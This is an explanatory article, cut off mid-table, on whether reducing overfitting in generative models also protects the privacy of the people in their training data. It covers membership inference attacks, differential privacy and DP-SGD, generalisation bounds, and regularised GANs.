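# Overfitting and privacy in generative models: do the two goals conflict?

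## Overfitting, memorisation and privacy: what the terms mean

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data resembling the data it learned from. Chatbots and image generators are the best-known kinds, but researchers also build generative models to produce synthetic patient records that can stand in for real ones. A model that reproduces its training examples has not learned the wider pattern behind them, and if the examples describe people, it can reveal those people's private information.

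Some researchers conclude that reducing overfitting improves both prediction and privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), an early study of how trained models leak their data, argued that overfitting harms both, so on this point machine learning and privacy research "have similar objectives". Papernot and Goodfellow (2018), in *Privacy and machine learning*, called privacy "an ally rather than a foe". In their example, a diagnostic model should learn that smokers are more likely to have heart disease, but not that an invented patient, Jane Smith, has it. Storing that fact will distort the predictions for patients whose records resemble hers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the same reasoning to GANs, which pair a generator with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real data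 from generated data. They argued that a GAN that learns the features of the population should reveal little about any individual.

It is just as easy to think that the two goals conflict. Privacy methods with a formal guarantee add random noise, which wipes out fine detail, so they reduce accuracy when it depends on that detail. The 2016 study itself warned of this loss of accuracy, and *Generative Models with Information-Theoretic Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports that generative models with such guarantees often produce poor samples unless the privacy setting is weak. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) traces the tension to training itself, because a network needs extensive exposure to good data to generate good data, but each repeated exposure to an example raises the risk that the network memorises it. The worry is greatest for the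 long tail, the many rare kinds of example that each appear once or a few times in a dataset, because the general pattern for each kind is nearly the same thing as the individual record.

### A small gap and a good model

Training adjusts a model's parameters so as to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits an example. A language model has a high loss on a text when it gives that text a low probability. The generalisation gap is the model's average loss on unseen data minus its average loss on its training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

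gap = E[ℓ(A(S), z)], with z from the population, − E[ℓ(A(S), z)], with z from S

where S is the training set, A(S) is the model that the training algorithm A produces from it, ℓ is the loss, and E is an average that also runs over the training sets one might have drawn. Test loss is the part before the minus sign, taken alone.

People often treat these two quantities as one. An invented example pulls them apart. Suppose four language models share a vocabulary of about 22,000 words:

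| Model | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives every word the same probability | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| B: brief training | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| C: longer training | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| D: far too much training | 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Model A has no gap. It is also perfectly private, because nothing in it depends on the data, but it is useless. Model C's gap is seven times as large as model B's, but model C is better because its test loss is lower.

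Overfitting means fitting the training data at the expense of unseen data, and researchers diagnose it from a growing gap between training and test loss or from a rising test loss. Model D shows both signs. From model B to model C, however, the gap grows while the test loss falls. A privacy defence that turned model C into model B would therefore "reduce overfitting" as measured by the gap but increase the test loss. If a paper reported only the gap, readers could not tell whether the defence had made the model better or worse on unseen data.

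Real classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and don't generate anything, show the same pattern. In the 2016 study, a classifier of hospital stays scored 67% on its training data and 52% on unseen data, while a classifier of shopping records with ten categories scored 99.9% and 87%. The gaps are similar, at about 15 and 13 points, but accuracy on unseen data differs by 35 points.

### The average and the single example

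Overfitting and the gap are averages over a dataset. Memorisation concerns single examples: it is the retention in a model of information about a particular training example beyond what the general pattern explains. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, call overfitting a global property of a model and memorisation a local one, and they give memorisation a score. Train the model with example i in the dataset, train it again without, and compare the probability that each version gives to the example:

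Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | all the data) − log P(xᵢ | all the data except xᵢ)

A score of 0 means that the example is equally probable whether or not the model has trained on it. A score of 10 means that the example is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable when the model has trained on it. Retraining once for every example would take too much computation, so the researchers split the data into parts, leave out one part at a time and average over repeated splits. They tested a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images and reconstructs them, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The scores ranged from about −180 to about 900, with a median of 97. The heavily memorised images were not always outliers, and memorisation could begin early in training, before the model would be considered overtrained.

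An average can miss this. Suppose a model trains on a million records, and its loss on 100 of them is 5 lower than it would have been if those 100 had been left out. The effect is large for those 100 people, but averaged over the whole dataset it adds only 0.0005 to the gap, which no one would notice. Evidence from classifiers is consistent with this. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), the models generalised well, but in 74% of them an attacker could still tell, with more than 90% precision, that 16 of 20,000 handwritten digits had been in the training set.

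Copying is the visible form of memorisation: output that reproduces a training example exactly or nearly so. For text, as *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes, a prominent definition is verbatim reproduction. Images need a measure of similarity. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) takes each generated sample, finds the training example with which it overlaps most, and averages that overlap, so that 1 means perfect copying. For a simple linear model trained on a single example the overlap is exactly 1. With many examples, n of them, it falls roughly as

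m ≈ √(2 log n / (n(1 + σ²)))

where σ² sets the strength of regularisation. A thousand examples bring the overlap down to about 0.12 without regularisation and 0.08 with σ² = 1. In this simple case, then, both more data and more regularisation reduce copying. Similarity measures have blind spots, though. Van den Burg and Williams point out that shifting a training image by a few pixels is enough to fool a naive comparison, and that a handful of clean samples cannot rule out a copy elsewhere.

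A model can also overfit without copying. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analysed diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. They studied a mathematically tractable kind of training, in which a wide network behaves like a simpler statistical method, with about as many training examples as each example has dimensions. In this setting, the training loss can fall to zero without the model generating copies, but its samples are poor because at about the same point it loses the structure of the real data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) emphasises that the same network can both generalise well and memorise, whereas older work tended to treat the two as opposites.

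### Measuring leakage

Researchers test what a model has retained by attacking it. Sometimes they plant a canary, an artificial secret such as an invented social security number, in the training data and check whether the model completes it more readily than a comparable number that was not in the data. More often they use membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe this test as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A referee trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker, who can query the model, guesses which it is.

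Membership alone can be sensitive because it may reveal that someone was a patient in a study of a particular disease. The risk also depends on how much the attacker can see. Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models*, distinguish black-box attackers, who in the strictest case have only the generated samples, from white-box attackers, who have some inside knowledge, such as the model's parameters or architecture.

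In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record is a member of the training set whenever the model's loss on it is low. A stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, accounts for the fact that some records are easy to fit even when the model hasn't trained on them. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checks under which curve the attacked model's loss is more likely.

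A membership inference attack gives every record a score, and the attacker picks a threshold above which to say "member". The true-positive rate is the share of members correctly identified, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) ran the LiRA attack against language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained in one pass over its data, and got AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70. Training a 44-million-parameter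 model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

The AUC is itself an average, so it can hide the exposure of a small group. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. In a training set of a million people, it would identify a thousand with certainty. Yet its AUC would be 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005 (they put it at about 51%), and most readers would take either figure to mean that the model is safe.

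Their remedy is to report the true-positive rate at a very low, fixed false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, an attacker who guesses finds 0.001% of the members, and the imagined attack finds about a hundred times as many. Average accuracy can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members, because it was good only at recognising non-members. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes reporting at low false-positive rates as the convention, with the ordinary AUC as a supplement. Older results often give only an AUC. A value near 0.5 shows that leakage is low on average, but a few people could still be badly exposed.

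Membership inference does not measure copying. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could infer that an example was in the training data and how easily an attacker could extract its text.

### Differential privacy, and one step of training under it

An attack can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack may only mean that a better one is still to come. For that reason researchers call a privacy measure a heuristic defence when its only support is how it fares against known attacks. Differential privacy (DP) offers a guarantee instead. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set O of possible outcomes,

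Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is 1.11 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and almost 3,000 when ε = 8, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee applies to the training procedure and covers anything done later with the model, including generating any number of samples. It is defined for single records, so a person whose data fill ten records gets a weaker guarantee, with roughly 10ε in place of ε.

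The definition also limits membership inference directly. It implies that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits any attacker to identifying about 0.27% of the training-set members. At ε = 8, the same formula gives a limit of 298%, which places no restriction on the attacker because it exceeds 100%. A model trained at ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but this bound would not be the reason.

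The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples and computes for each a gradient, the direction and amount by which changing the parameters would change the loss. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little way against the average. DP-SGD changes the middle of this procedure. In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), slightly simplified, one step on a batch B runs:

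1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each example i separately.
2. Clip it to a maximum length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σC, and divide by the batch size: g̃ = (Σḡᵢ + z)/|B|.
4. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate.

For example, a model with one parameter might be trained on a batch of four patients whose gradients are 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and 10. The last belongs to Jane Smith, whose record is unusual. Ordinary training would average the gradients to 2.8, nearly all of it due to her. With C = 1, her gradient shrinks to 1, the sum is 2.1 and the average is about 0.5. Noise with σ = 1 then shifts the sum by about 1 either way, as much as her clipped gradient does, so an observer cannot easily tell whether she was in the batch. Many developers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to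 privacy, usually after averaging. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that DP-SGD must clip each example's gradient before averaging, because only then is each record's influence bounded.

Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and a procedure called an accountant tracks the total over the whole run. Clipping and noise can also reduce accuracy. Shrinking the influence of Jane's record helped the model if the record was a mistake, but if it was the only case of a rare disease in the data, the model lost most of what it could have learned about that disease. Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with a differential privacy guarantee from the start.

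### Regularisation and the four parts of the claim

*On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) defines regularisation as any modification to a learning algorithm that aims to reduce the generalisation gap and mitigate overfitting. These modifications are meant to keep the model from fitting the peculiarities of its training set. Weight decay penalises large parameters, which a network tends to need for sharp responses to specific examples. Dropout switches off randomly selected units at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any single unit. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving.

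Other methods limit a network's sensitivity, meaning how far its output can move when its input moves a little. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz condition:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for some constant K. Wu and colleagues studied three ways of imposing it on a GAN's discriminator: keeping every weight within a narrow range, penalising steep gradients, and rescaling each layer's weight matrix (spectral normalisation). This is sensitivity to a change in the input. DP limits the effect of a change in the training set, which is a different thing, and a network can satisfy a Lipschitz condition while its parameters still depend heavily on one person's record.

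DP-SGD can also be described as a regulariser, because clipping and noise both limit how closely the model fits individual examples. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping, however, are heuristic defences that carry no privacy guarantee when used alone. In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024), a study of image classifiers, such techniques narrowed the gap, but the classifiers still memorised some samples early in training, even with early stopping.

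The claim that privacy and good learning go together is therefore several claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. Regularisation reduces leakage. The test is to train the same model with and without it and attack both, preferably at a low false-positive rate.
2. Privacy defences improve generalisation. This could mean a smaller gap or a lower test loss. There is a proof that DP bounds the gap, but model A in the table above would satisfy that bound as well.
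3. Privacy defences stabilise training. In learning theory a stable algorithm is one whose result barely changes when one record does, and DP implies a form of that. People who train GANs mean something else by the word, namely that a run does not diverge or collapse into producing a few near-identical outputs.
4. Privacy defences reduce unfairness. Here an overall average is no help, and the comparison has to go group by group, for the quality of what the model produces and for how much it leaks. Small groups supply many of the rare examples on which clipping and noise fall hardest, so this is the part of the claim that the second intuition threatens most directly.

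## What has been proved about privacy and generalisation

The idea that privacy defences improve generalisation has been proved, provided that generalisation means a small gap between training and test loss. The proof uses stability, a property that learning theorists have used since the 1970s to show that training loss is a good guide to test loss. In the words of *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), "stable algorithms cannot overfit". Differential privacy is a strong form of stability. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, call the link between differential privacy and generalisation folklore among specialists. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, credit it to Frank McSherry, who had noticed it by 2008.

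### From differential privacy to a small gap

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as a classifier's error does, and that the training algorithm A is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. The argument then has four steps.

1. Take two training sets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any record z. For every threshold t, "the loss on z is above t" describes a set of possible outcomes of training, so the privacy guarantee applies to it: Pr[ℓ(A(S′), z) > t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ℓ(A(S), z) > t].
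2. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all t from 0 to 1. Summing both sides gives E[ℓ(A(S′), z)] ≤ e^ε × E[ℓ(A(S), z)]. As neither average can exceed 1, they differ by at most e^ε − 1. This is the stability property.
3. Now draw S at random from the population, draw one fresh record, and swap it in for record zᵢ to get S′. A model trained on S′ has never seen zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ is the test loss. A model trained on S has seen zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ is the training loss.
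4. S and S′ differ in one record, so step 2 applies to them, and the gap is at most e^ε − 1.

If δ is above zero, it is added to the bound. Step 3 is exact because, as Yeom and colleagues note, the gap equals the average effect of such a swap on the loss of the record swapped out. Wu and colleagues used the same steps to bound the gap in a GAN's discriminator loss.

The bound is useful only for small ε:

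| ε | Bound on the gap, e^ε − 1 | Highest test loss if training loss is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.37 |

When losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once e^ε reaches 2, at ε ≈ 0.69. At ε = 1 the bound is 1.72, which every algorithm satisfies, even one that publishes its training data.

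The inequality in step 2 is more informative than the bound people usually derive from it. It implies that test loss is at most e^ε times training loss. As the last column of the table shows, this still rules out some values of test loss at ε = 1 or 2 if the model fits its training data well. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so training loss would have to be below about 0.0003 for the inequality to rule out any.

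The derivation needs differential privacy to hold when one record is replaced, but many systems guarantee it only when one record is added or removed. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an add-or-remove ε counts as 2ε in the table. The bound therefore no longer limits the generalisation gap once the add-or-remove ε reaches about 0.35.

### Guarantees for a single training run

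The bound above is an average over many possible datasets and training runs, but a hospital that trains one model on one dataset would like a guarantee about that model. Dwork and colleagues needed such a guarantee because they were studying analysts who reuse the same data many times. When an analyst runs thousands of queries on one dataset, a guarantee that holds on average will fail for some of them. Entrants in the machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle reuse data in this way. They submit model after model, making adjustments based on each one's score on a fixed test set, and the organisers' final check on unused data often shows that the entrants have overfitted to the test set.

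For δ = 0, Dwork and colleagues proved that with enough records the gap exceeds 2ε only with a small probability β, which the analyst can choose. To keep the gap below τ, it is enough to have ε ≤ τ/2 and at least 12 ln(4/β)/τ² records. They also proved a version for δ above zero, which is the kind of guarantee that DP-SGD gives, but it requires an extremely small δ. Bassily and colleagues removed most of that difficulty. For the average loss over n records, their theorem is

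Pr[gap ≥ 18ε] < δ/ε, provided that n ≥ (1/ε²) ln(4ε/δ)

with ε below 1/3 and δ below ε/4. The next table works out what each result requires for a gap below 0.1, with 99% confidence in the three lower rows.

| Result | Largest ε | Largest δ | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | 0.095 | 0 | any number |
| Dwork and colleagues, δ = 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 7,200 |
| Dwork and colleagues, δ > 0 | 0.025 | 10⁻¹¹⁶ | 28,800 |
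| Bassily and colleagues | 0.0056 | 0.00006 | 194,000 |

Bassily and colleagues replaced an unrealistic δ with a practical one, but the factor of 18 makes their theorem uninformative when ε is above 1/18 (about 0.056). The results for single runs therefore give sharper guarantees but cover a narrower range of ε.

Bassily and colleagues also showed that the form of their result cannot be improved by much. Their counterexample is an algorithm that divides the data into blocks, each holding a fraction α of the records, and publishes each block in full with probability δ. It then outputs a function that equals 1 on the published records and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and the same δ. With probability at least δ/(2α), it publishes at least one block, and the function then averages at least α on the training data but 0 on the population. When α = ε,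 this probability of failure is within a factor of two of the theorem's limit.

DP-SGD's guarantees have δ > 0, a case theorists are still working on. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) describes the case of δ = 0 as readily bounded and δ > 0 as harder, and derives a new high-probability bound for ε up to 1/2. One term of the bound grows as n√(δ/ε), so for a million records δ has to be well below ε × 10⁻¹² for the bound to be informative. The paper acknowledges that the practical implications of its bounds are not yet fully clear. None of these theorems gives a useful limit on the generalisation gap for a generative model trained at an ε of 2 or 8, so the gap has to be measured, though it may well be small.

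### From a gap to an attack

If privacy implies a small generalisation gap, then a model with a large gap is not private. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this with an attacker whose success they could calculate from the gap alone. The attacker needs to know only B, the largest possible loss. Given a record with loss ℓ, it classifies the record as a non-member with probability ℓ/B and as a member otherwise.

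Yeom and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. This attacker's true-positive rate is 1 − (training loss)/B, and its false-positive rate is 1 − (test loss)/B. Subtracting gives

advantage = gap/B

For a classifier whose loss is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, the attacker answers "member" whenever the classifier is right, and the advantage equals the gap in accuracy between training data and unseen data. The classifier of hospital stays mentioned earlier is 67% accurate on its training data and 52% accurate on unseen data, so this attacker has an advantage of 0.15 and would be right 57.5% of the time in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack is crude, so its advantage is a lower bound on what an attacker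 who knows more can achieve. For example, Yeom and colleagues worked out the advantage against a model that predicts a number with normally distributed errors, when the attacker knows how widely the errors spread. If errors spread twice as widely on unseen data as on training data, their formula gives an advantage of 0.32.

They also proved that ε-differential privacy limits every attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1. Since one particular attacker has an advantage of gap/B, the two theorems together give another proof that the gap cannot exceed B(e^ε − 1).

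This result is the strongest support for treating overfitting and leakage as one problem. A model with a generalisation gap must leak some membership information, so any defence that eliminates membership inference must also eliminate the gap. But the guaranteed leak is small when the maximum possible loss is very high. If a language model's loss can reach 20, a gap of 0.7 guarantees an advantage of only 0.035.

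### Leakage without overfitting

The converse is false, because a model can leak everything about membership with almost no generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues proved this by constructing a training algorithm that colludes with the attacker. The two share secret keys to a pair of functions, F and G, whose outputs look random to anyone without the keys. The algorithm trains a model in the ordinary way, then modifies it to output G(x) on the input F(x) for each training record x. To test whether x was in the training set, the attacker submits F(x) and checks whether the model returns G(x). Using several keys makes a chance match unlikely.

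With k keys, n records, inputs of d bits and losses up to B, the hidden responses add at most

k × n × B / 2^d

to the gap, plus the tiny probability that a fresh record happens to duplicate one in the training set. Take ten keys, a million records, 100-bit inputs and B = 1. The addition to the gap is then about 10⁻²³, which no test could detect. If the answers are single bits, a non-member passes all ten checks about once in a thousand times, so the attacker's advantage is about 99.9%.

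Real training algorithms are not designed to help attackers, so this proof shows only that it is possible to hide the responses in a model with almost no harm to its performance on ordinary inputs. Yeom and colleagues found that real networks can store them too. They trained deep image classifiers on data with the secret input–answer pairs mixed in, and the attacker could tell which examples were in the training data, while the classifiers lost little accuracy.

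Leakage without a visible gap needs no conspiracy if the model memorises only a few records. Suppose that one record in a training set of 100,000 contains a nine-digit identity number. A model that knows nothing about the number has to spread its probability over a billion possibilities, which gives a loss of about 30 bits (measured with logarithms to base 2). A model that has memorised the number has a loss near zero. The mean training loss therefore falls by

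30 / 100,000 = 0.0003 bits

and the test loss does not change. For the person concerned, the leak is complete. For the developer, it is lost in the noise. If losses vary from record to record with a standard deviation of 5 bits, an estimate of test loss from 10,000 records has a standard error of 0.05 bits, more than 150 times the effect.

Differential privacy would have protected this person, because the inequality in step 2 of the derivation holds for each record separately. If the loss on the number is 30 bits when the record is left out of the training set, it must average at least 30/e^ε bits over the randomness in training when the record is included. That is 27 bits at ε = 0.1, 11 bits at ε = 1 and 4 bits at ε = 2. Differential privacy implies a small gap, but a small gap does not guarantee this protection. A defence tested only by its effect on the gap may therefore give no protection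 to the people most at risk.

### An averaged privacy that equals the gap

One form of privacy does coincide exactly with good generalisation. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, looked for a definition of privacy weak enough to be equivalent to a small gap. Differential privacy takes the worst case twice: over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, and over all outcomes of training. Wang and colleagues replaced both worst cases with averages. Their measure is

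E[ log( p(h | Z) / p(h | Z′) ) ]

where p(h | Z) is the probability that training on dataset Z produces the model h, and Z′ is Z with one record z replaced by a fresh record z′. The average runs over the datasets one might draw, the fresh record and the models that training on Z might produce.

The equivalence holds for algorithms that choose a model at random, with probability proportional to exp(−total training loss − r(h)), where r(h) is an optional penalty that acts as a regulariser. The loss on a record must be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, which is also the usual loss for language models. Under these conditions the proof is short. Z and Z′ share every record but one, so nearly everything in the ratio cancels:

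log( p(h | Z) / p(h | Z′) ) = ℓ(h, z′) − ℓ(h, z) + terms that average to zero

The model h was trained on z but not on z′, so the right-hand side averages to test loss minus training loss. The averaged privacy loss therefore equals this generalisation gap.

For these algorithms, protecting individuals and learning the general pattern are the same goal, provided that privacy means the average person's privacy. Wang and colleagues consider the use of an average an advantage. Peculiar datasets that almost never occur can make the worst-case ε huge, and a data holder may still want to know how well a typical user is protected. They also point out that their measure is much less sensitive to outliers.

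That insensitivity is a problem for the person whose identity number the model memorised. If a typical dataset of 100,000 records contains one such person and the model reveals nothing about anyone else, the averaged privacy loss is 0.0003 bits, the same as the gap, and the algorithm is almost perfectly private by this measure. The equivalence also holds only for the class of algorithms that Wang and colleagues studied. That class includes several standard ways of adding noise to an answer, but developers train large generative models by gradient descent, which does not draw models from this distribution.

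### Gaps and attacks in trained classifiers

The theorems do not show how closely leakage follows the generalisation gap in ordinary training, or whether regularisation can reduce leakage without making the model worse. Two studies bear on these questions, but they tested classifiers, not generative models.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, ran a large set of attacks against image classifiers while varying the data, the network and the training method. They found that attack success correlated strongly with the generalisation gap, both across datasets and during a single training run. The best attack was right 82% of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and 66% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. When they gave 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images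 wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them, the best attack improved to 87%. These figures are for an auditor who tunes the attack using the true membership list, so a real attacker would usually do somewhat worse.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the generalisation gap is a fair guide to average leakage but a poor one to leakage from the most exposed records, as one would expect from the one-record arithmetic. The same wrong labels that raised average attack success hardly changed the share of members an attacker could find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The highest share for any attack was 9.4% before the labels were changed and 9.2% after. The two measures can also rank classifiers differently. Average attack success was slightly lower for a classifier trained on ImageNet100 than for the CIFAR-10 classifier, at 63% against 66%, but at the low false-positive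 rate the best attack found 6.4% of the ImageNet100 members and only 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 members. A developer who ranked the two by average attack success would have picked the wrong one as safer for the people most easily identified, although the classifiers had different architectures, so the data may not be the whole cause of the difference.

In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) found that adding parameters alone generally made their classifiers more accurate on unseen data but easier to attack. When they also strengthened regularisation through early stopping, a larger network could match a smaller one's accuracy while leaking less, and in some cases it was both more accurate and more private.

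The analysis shows where the leak comes from in a simpler setting, logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. For a record in the training set, the model's output is distributed like that of a model that never saw the record, but shifted towards the record's correct label, and the attacker detects this shift. In the data analysed, a few features carry the real pattern and many faint ones carry none of it. A large model can use the faint features to fit errors in the training labels without spoiling its predictions for new records, so it can fit its training set perfectly and still generalise well.

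This result supports the optimistic view only in part. Tan and colleagues found that for any fixed network, strengthening regularisation beyond a certain point continues to reduce leakage but also reduces accuracy on unseen data. Privacy and accuracy both improved when they changed the network's size and regularisation together. Their CIFAR-10 classifier shows the same tension during training. Between 15 and 250 passes over the data, losses generally fell on both training and unseen images, but they fell faster on the training images, and attacks became more accurate. Stopping earlier would have protected the training images better but left higher losses on many unseen images. Tan and colleagues measured the average success of a simple loss-threshold attack, so their results do not settle what happens to the most exposed records.

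### What the theorems leave out

Every theorem above that derives generalisation from differential privacy bounds the gap between training and test loss. None of them bounds the test loss itself, which is the training loss plus the gap. Bassily and colleagues state that a stable algorithm's training error is a good guide to its error on the population even when both are high.

The noise that provides privacy tends to raise the training loss. For example, a classifier might get 1% of its training records and 10% of unseen records wrong, a gap of 9 points. Retrained with ε = 0.1, it might get 30% of its training records wrong. The inequality in step 2 then guarantees an error of at most about 33% on unseen records, so the gap has shrunk to at most about 3 points, but the error on unseen records has roughly tripled.

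Theorists can also prove limits on the test loss, but only with further assumptions. Bassily and colleagues show that a differentially private algorithm can come within α of the best achievable test loss if the loss does not change too steeply and is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The algorithm needs roughly √d/α² records for a model with d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a billion parameters and α = 0.1, that is about 3 million records. With enough data, the increase in test loss due to privacy can therefore be made as small as one likes. However, neural networks do not have convex losses, and the result assumes enough records from the whole population, whereas rare groups have too few. Vitaly Feldman later proved that for some long-tailed data, a learner must memorise rare examples to reach the lowest possible test loss.

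## GANs trained with Lipschitz regularisation

Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to test the link between overfitting and privacy in generative models. Their theory concerned differential privacy, but the experiments in their 2019 NeurIPS paper used Lipschitz regularisation, which developers had already adopted to make GANs train more reliably. If this regularisation also reduced leakage, a single change to training would help with generalisation, privacy and stability.

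### How a limit on the discriminator works

In a GAN, the generator g turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator d gives each image x a score, which should be high for real images and low for generated ones. Training looks for a solution to

min over g, max over d: E[φ(d(x))] + E[φ(1 − d(g(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. Setting φ(t) = log t gives the original GAN objective, and φ(t) = t gives the Wasserstein objective. Each round of training has two steps:

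1. Adjust the discriminator to raise its scores for a batch of real images and lower its scores for a batch of generated ones.
2. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator so that its images score higher.

The generator never sees the training data. Whatever it learns about a person in the data reaches it through the discriminator.

Training can stall if the discriminator becomes too good. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) explains that when real and generated images do not overlap, some discriminator can separate them perfectly. Its score is then flat around each generated image, which gives the generator no direction in which to improve. A Lipschitz limit stops the score from changing abruptly between similar images, which leaves a slope for the generator to follow.

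The same limit might also hinder memorisation, because the discriminator can single out a training photograph only by scoring it well above similar photographs outside the training set, and the limit restricts how steeply the score can rise. But photographs are far apart when measured pixel by pixel. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, and if two faces differ by 0.1 in each of them, the distance between them is 0.1 × √12,288 ≈ 11. With K = 1, their raw scores can differ by 11, which is enough to move a score on a 0-to-1 scale from 0.004 to 0.996.

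Weight clipping is the simplest way to impose a Lipschitz limit. After each update, the developer moves any weight outside a narrow range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of that range. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), this biases the discriminator towards functions that are much too simple.

The gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ × E[(‖∇d(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

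Here x̂ is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the slope is 1 and 4λ when the slope is 3. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), it gave faster training and better images than weight clipping on CIFAR-10. The penalty applies only at the sampled points, and *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) warns that this leaves large regions unchecked.

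Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix W by σ(W), the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. Three layers that stretch their inputs by up to 2, 3 and 1.5 times could together stretch them by up to 9 times. After the division, the whole network can stretch them by a factor of at most 1, as long as the functions between the layers don't add any stretching. Miyato and colleagues argue that this lets the discriminator use many features of an image, whereas weight clipping tends to make it rely on a few.

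### The experiment on faces and tissue

Wu and colleagues trained DCGANs, a standard type of GAN for images, on two datasets. One contained 13,233 face photographs, and they trained on a random half. The other contained image patches of breast-cancer tissue, with 22,383 for training and 14,157 held back. Every run lasted 400 passes over the data. The attacker had the trained discriminator and guessed that an image was in the training set if the discriminator scored it above a threshold.

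They measured the gap in the discriminator's loss and used the Inception score to measure image quality. The score is high when a pretrained image classifier recognises each generated image confidently and the images are varied.

| Objective and limit | Faces: gap | Faces: AUC | Faces: Inception score | Tissue: gap | Tissue: AUC | Tissue: Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no limit | 0.581 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.138 | 0.531 | 2.15 |
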